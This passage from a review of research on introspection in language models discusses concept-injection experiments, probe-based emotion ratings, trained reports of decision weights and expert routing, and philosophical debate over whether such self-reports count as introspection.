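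Concept injection does better on this test because the text is the same with and without an injection, so an outsider who reads only the prompt can't do better than chance. But Rubin and colleagues found that an outsider with a probe can sometimes do better than the model. So whether a model has privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to look at. Song and colleagues propose comparing a model's report with what a third party could achieve without special knowledge, using no more computation than the model.

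Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether a model can report what causes its choices. They trained GPT-4o to make decisions using random weights for different features, much like someone who cares twice as much about a flat's light as about its rent. The model could then state the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Because the weights were random, it couldn't have worked them out from common sense. But it might have learned them as facts from its training examples rather than by observing what drives its choices. A fair test would compare its reports with those of another model that had been given the same examples and asked about the first model's weights.

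### States that nobody injected

Injections are artificial and never occur in training. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, instead studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. They trained probes on contrasting texts, such as happy and sad ones, and used the probes to score a small Llama model's activations at each turn of 40 conversations. They then asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was.

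The model's most likely answers were nearly always the same one or few numbers, so the researchers calculated an expected rating by multiplying each number by the probability the model gave it and adding the results. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its most likely answer is 7, but its expected rating is 7.4. The expected ratings correlated with the probe's scores at 0.40 to 0.76. They also shifted as predicted when the researchers changed the activations along the probe's direction.

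This shows that the ratings are grounded in something inside the model, but not that they meet Lindsey's fourth criterion. Activity that makes a model more likely to write cheerful text could also make it more likely to write a high number, without the model representing that it is in any particular state.

Geiping asked models about internal states for which the correct answer was known. Many models contain a large number of subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping asked models questions such as which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat", and trained them on the correct answers. Models learned to answer many of these questions, including in ordinary conversation. But when two experts were almost tied, the model could identify the pair but only guess which ranked higher. Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense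 of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection. The result shows that training can make some reports about internal states more accurate, if researchers have correct answers to train on.

### Whether noticing an anomaly is introspection

Singh and colleagues think none of the evidence they reviewed establishes introspection in a strong sense. A model has to use its activations to label a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection. They argue that introspection needs a *second-order* process, which is about another of the system's own computations and can fail separately from it, as when someone gets a sum right but has no confidence in the answer. Noticing something unusual could be ordinary processing, whether the oddity is in the text or the activations.

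Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly does count as introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't merely translate the change into an answer. The models they tested had to respond to an injected concept with the label of a position, so the concept itself couldn't supply the answer.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Zakharova (2025) sets a stricter standard for introspection than either. She argues that language models lack a subject who persists over time, and that their reports rest on public text that could equally support a judgement about another system. She also objects that if monitoring and controlling one's own states were enough for introspection, many self-regulating systems would qualify. Her point about public text doesn't fit concept injection well, since the text stays the same. But Qwen tends to say that another model had received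 an injection, which supports her doubt that such reports are about the system that makes them.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. The rest can be tested, because the stronger view predicts that a model could distinguish a change in its own state from a change in its input or in another model. The open models tested in these ways mostly did badly. Their reports can still be useful as a sign that something has disturbed the model, as long as nobody relies on them to identify the disturbance.

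### Which claims the experiments reach

"I detect an injected thought about bread" is a claim about one current state, so it is closest to a claim about appearance. The experimenter can check that the bread vector is present and that the report depends on it, but not that bread appears to the model in any way. The results on Plunkett's weights and the forced word "bread" bear on claims about process, and they are mixed. Claims about the general character of experience remain untested. If a model describes its thinking as fluid or crystalline, as models did in DeTure's survey, a researcher has nothing to compare the description with.

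None of these experiments tests whether a model has experience. Lindsey leaves that question aside, and Martorell and Bianchi define introspection in a way that doesn't depend on the answer. Researchers can base brain measures on cases in which they already trust people's reports, but they have no such cases for language models. They trained the probe for happiness, for example, on text that people would call happy.
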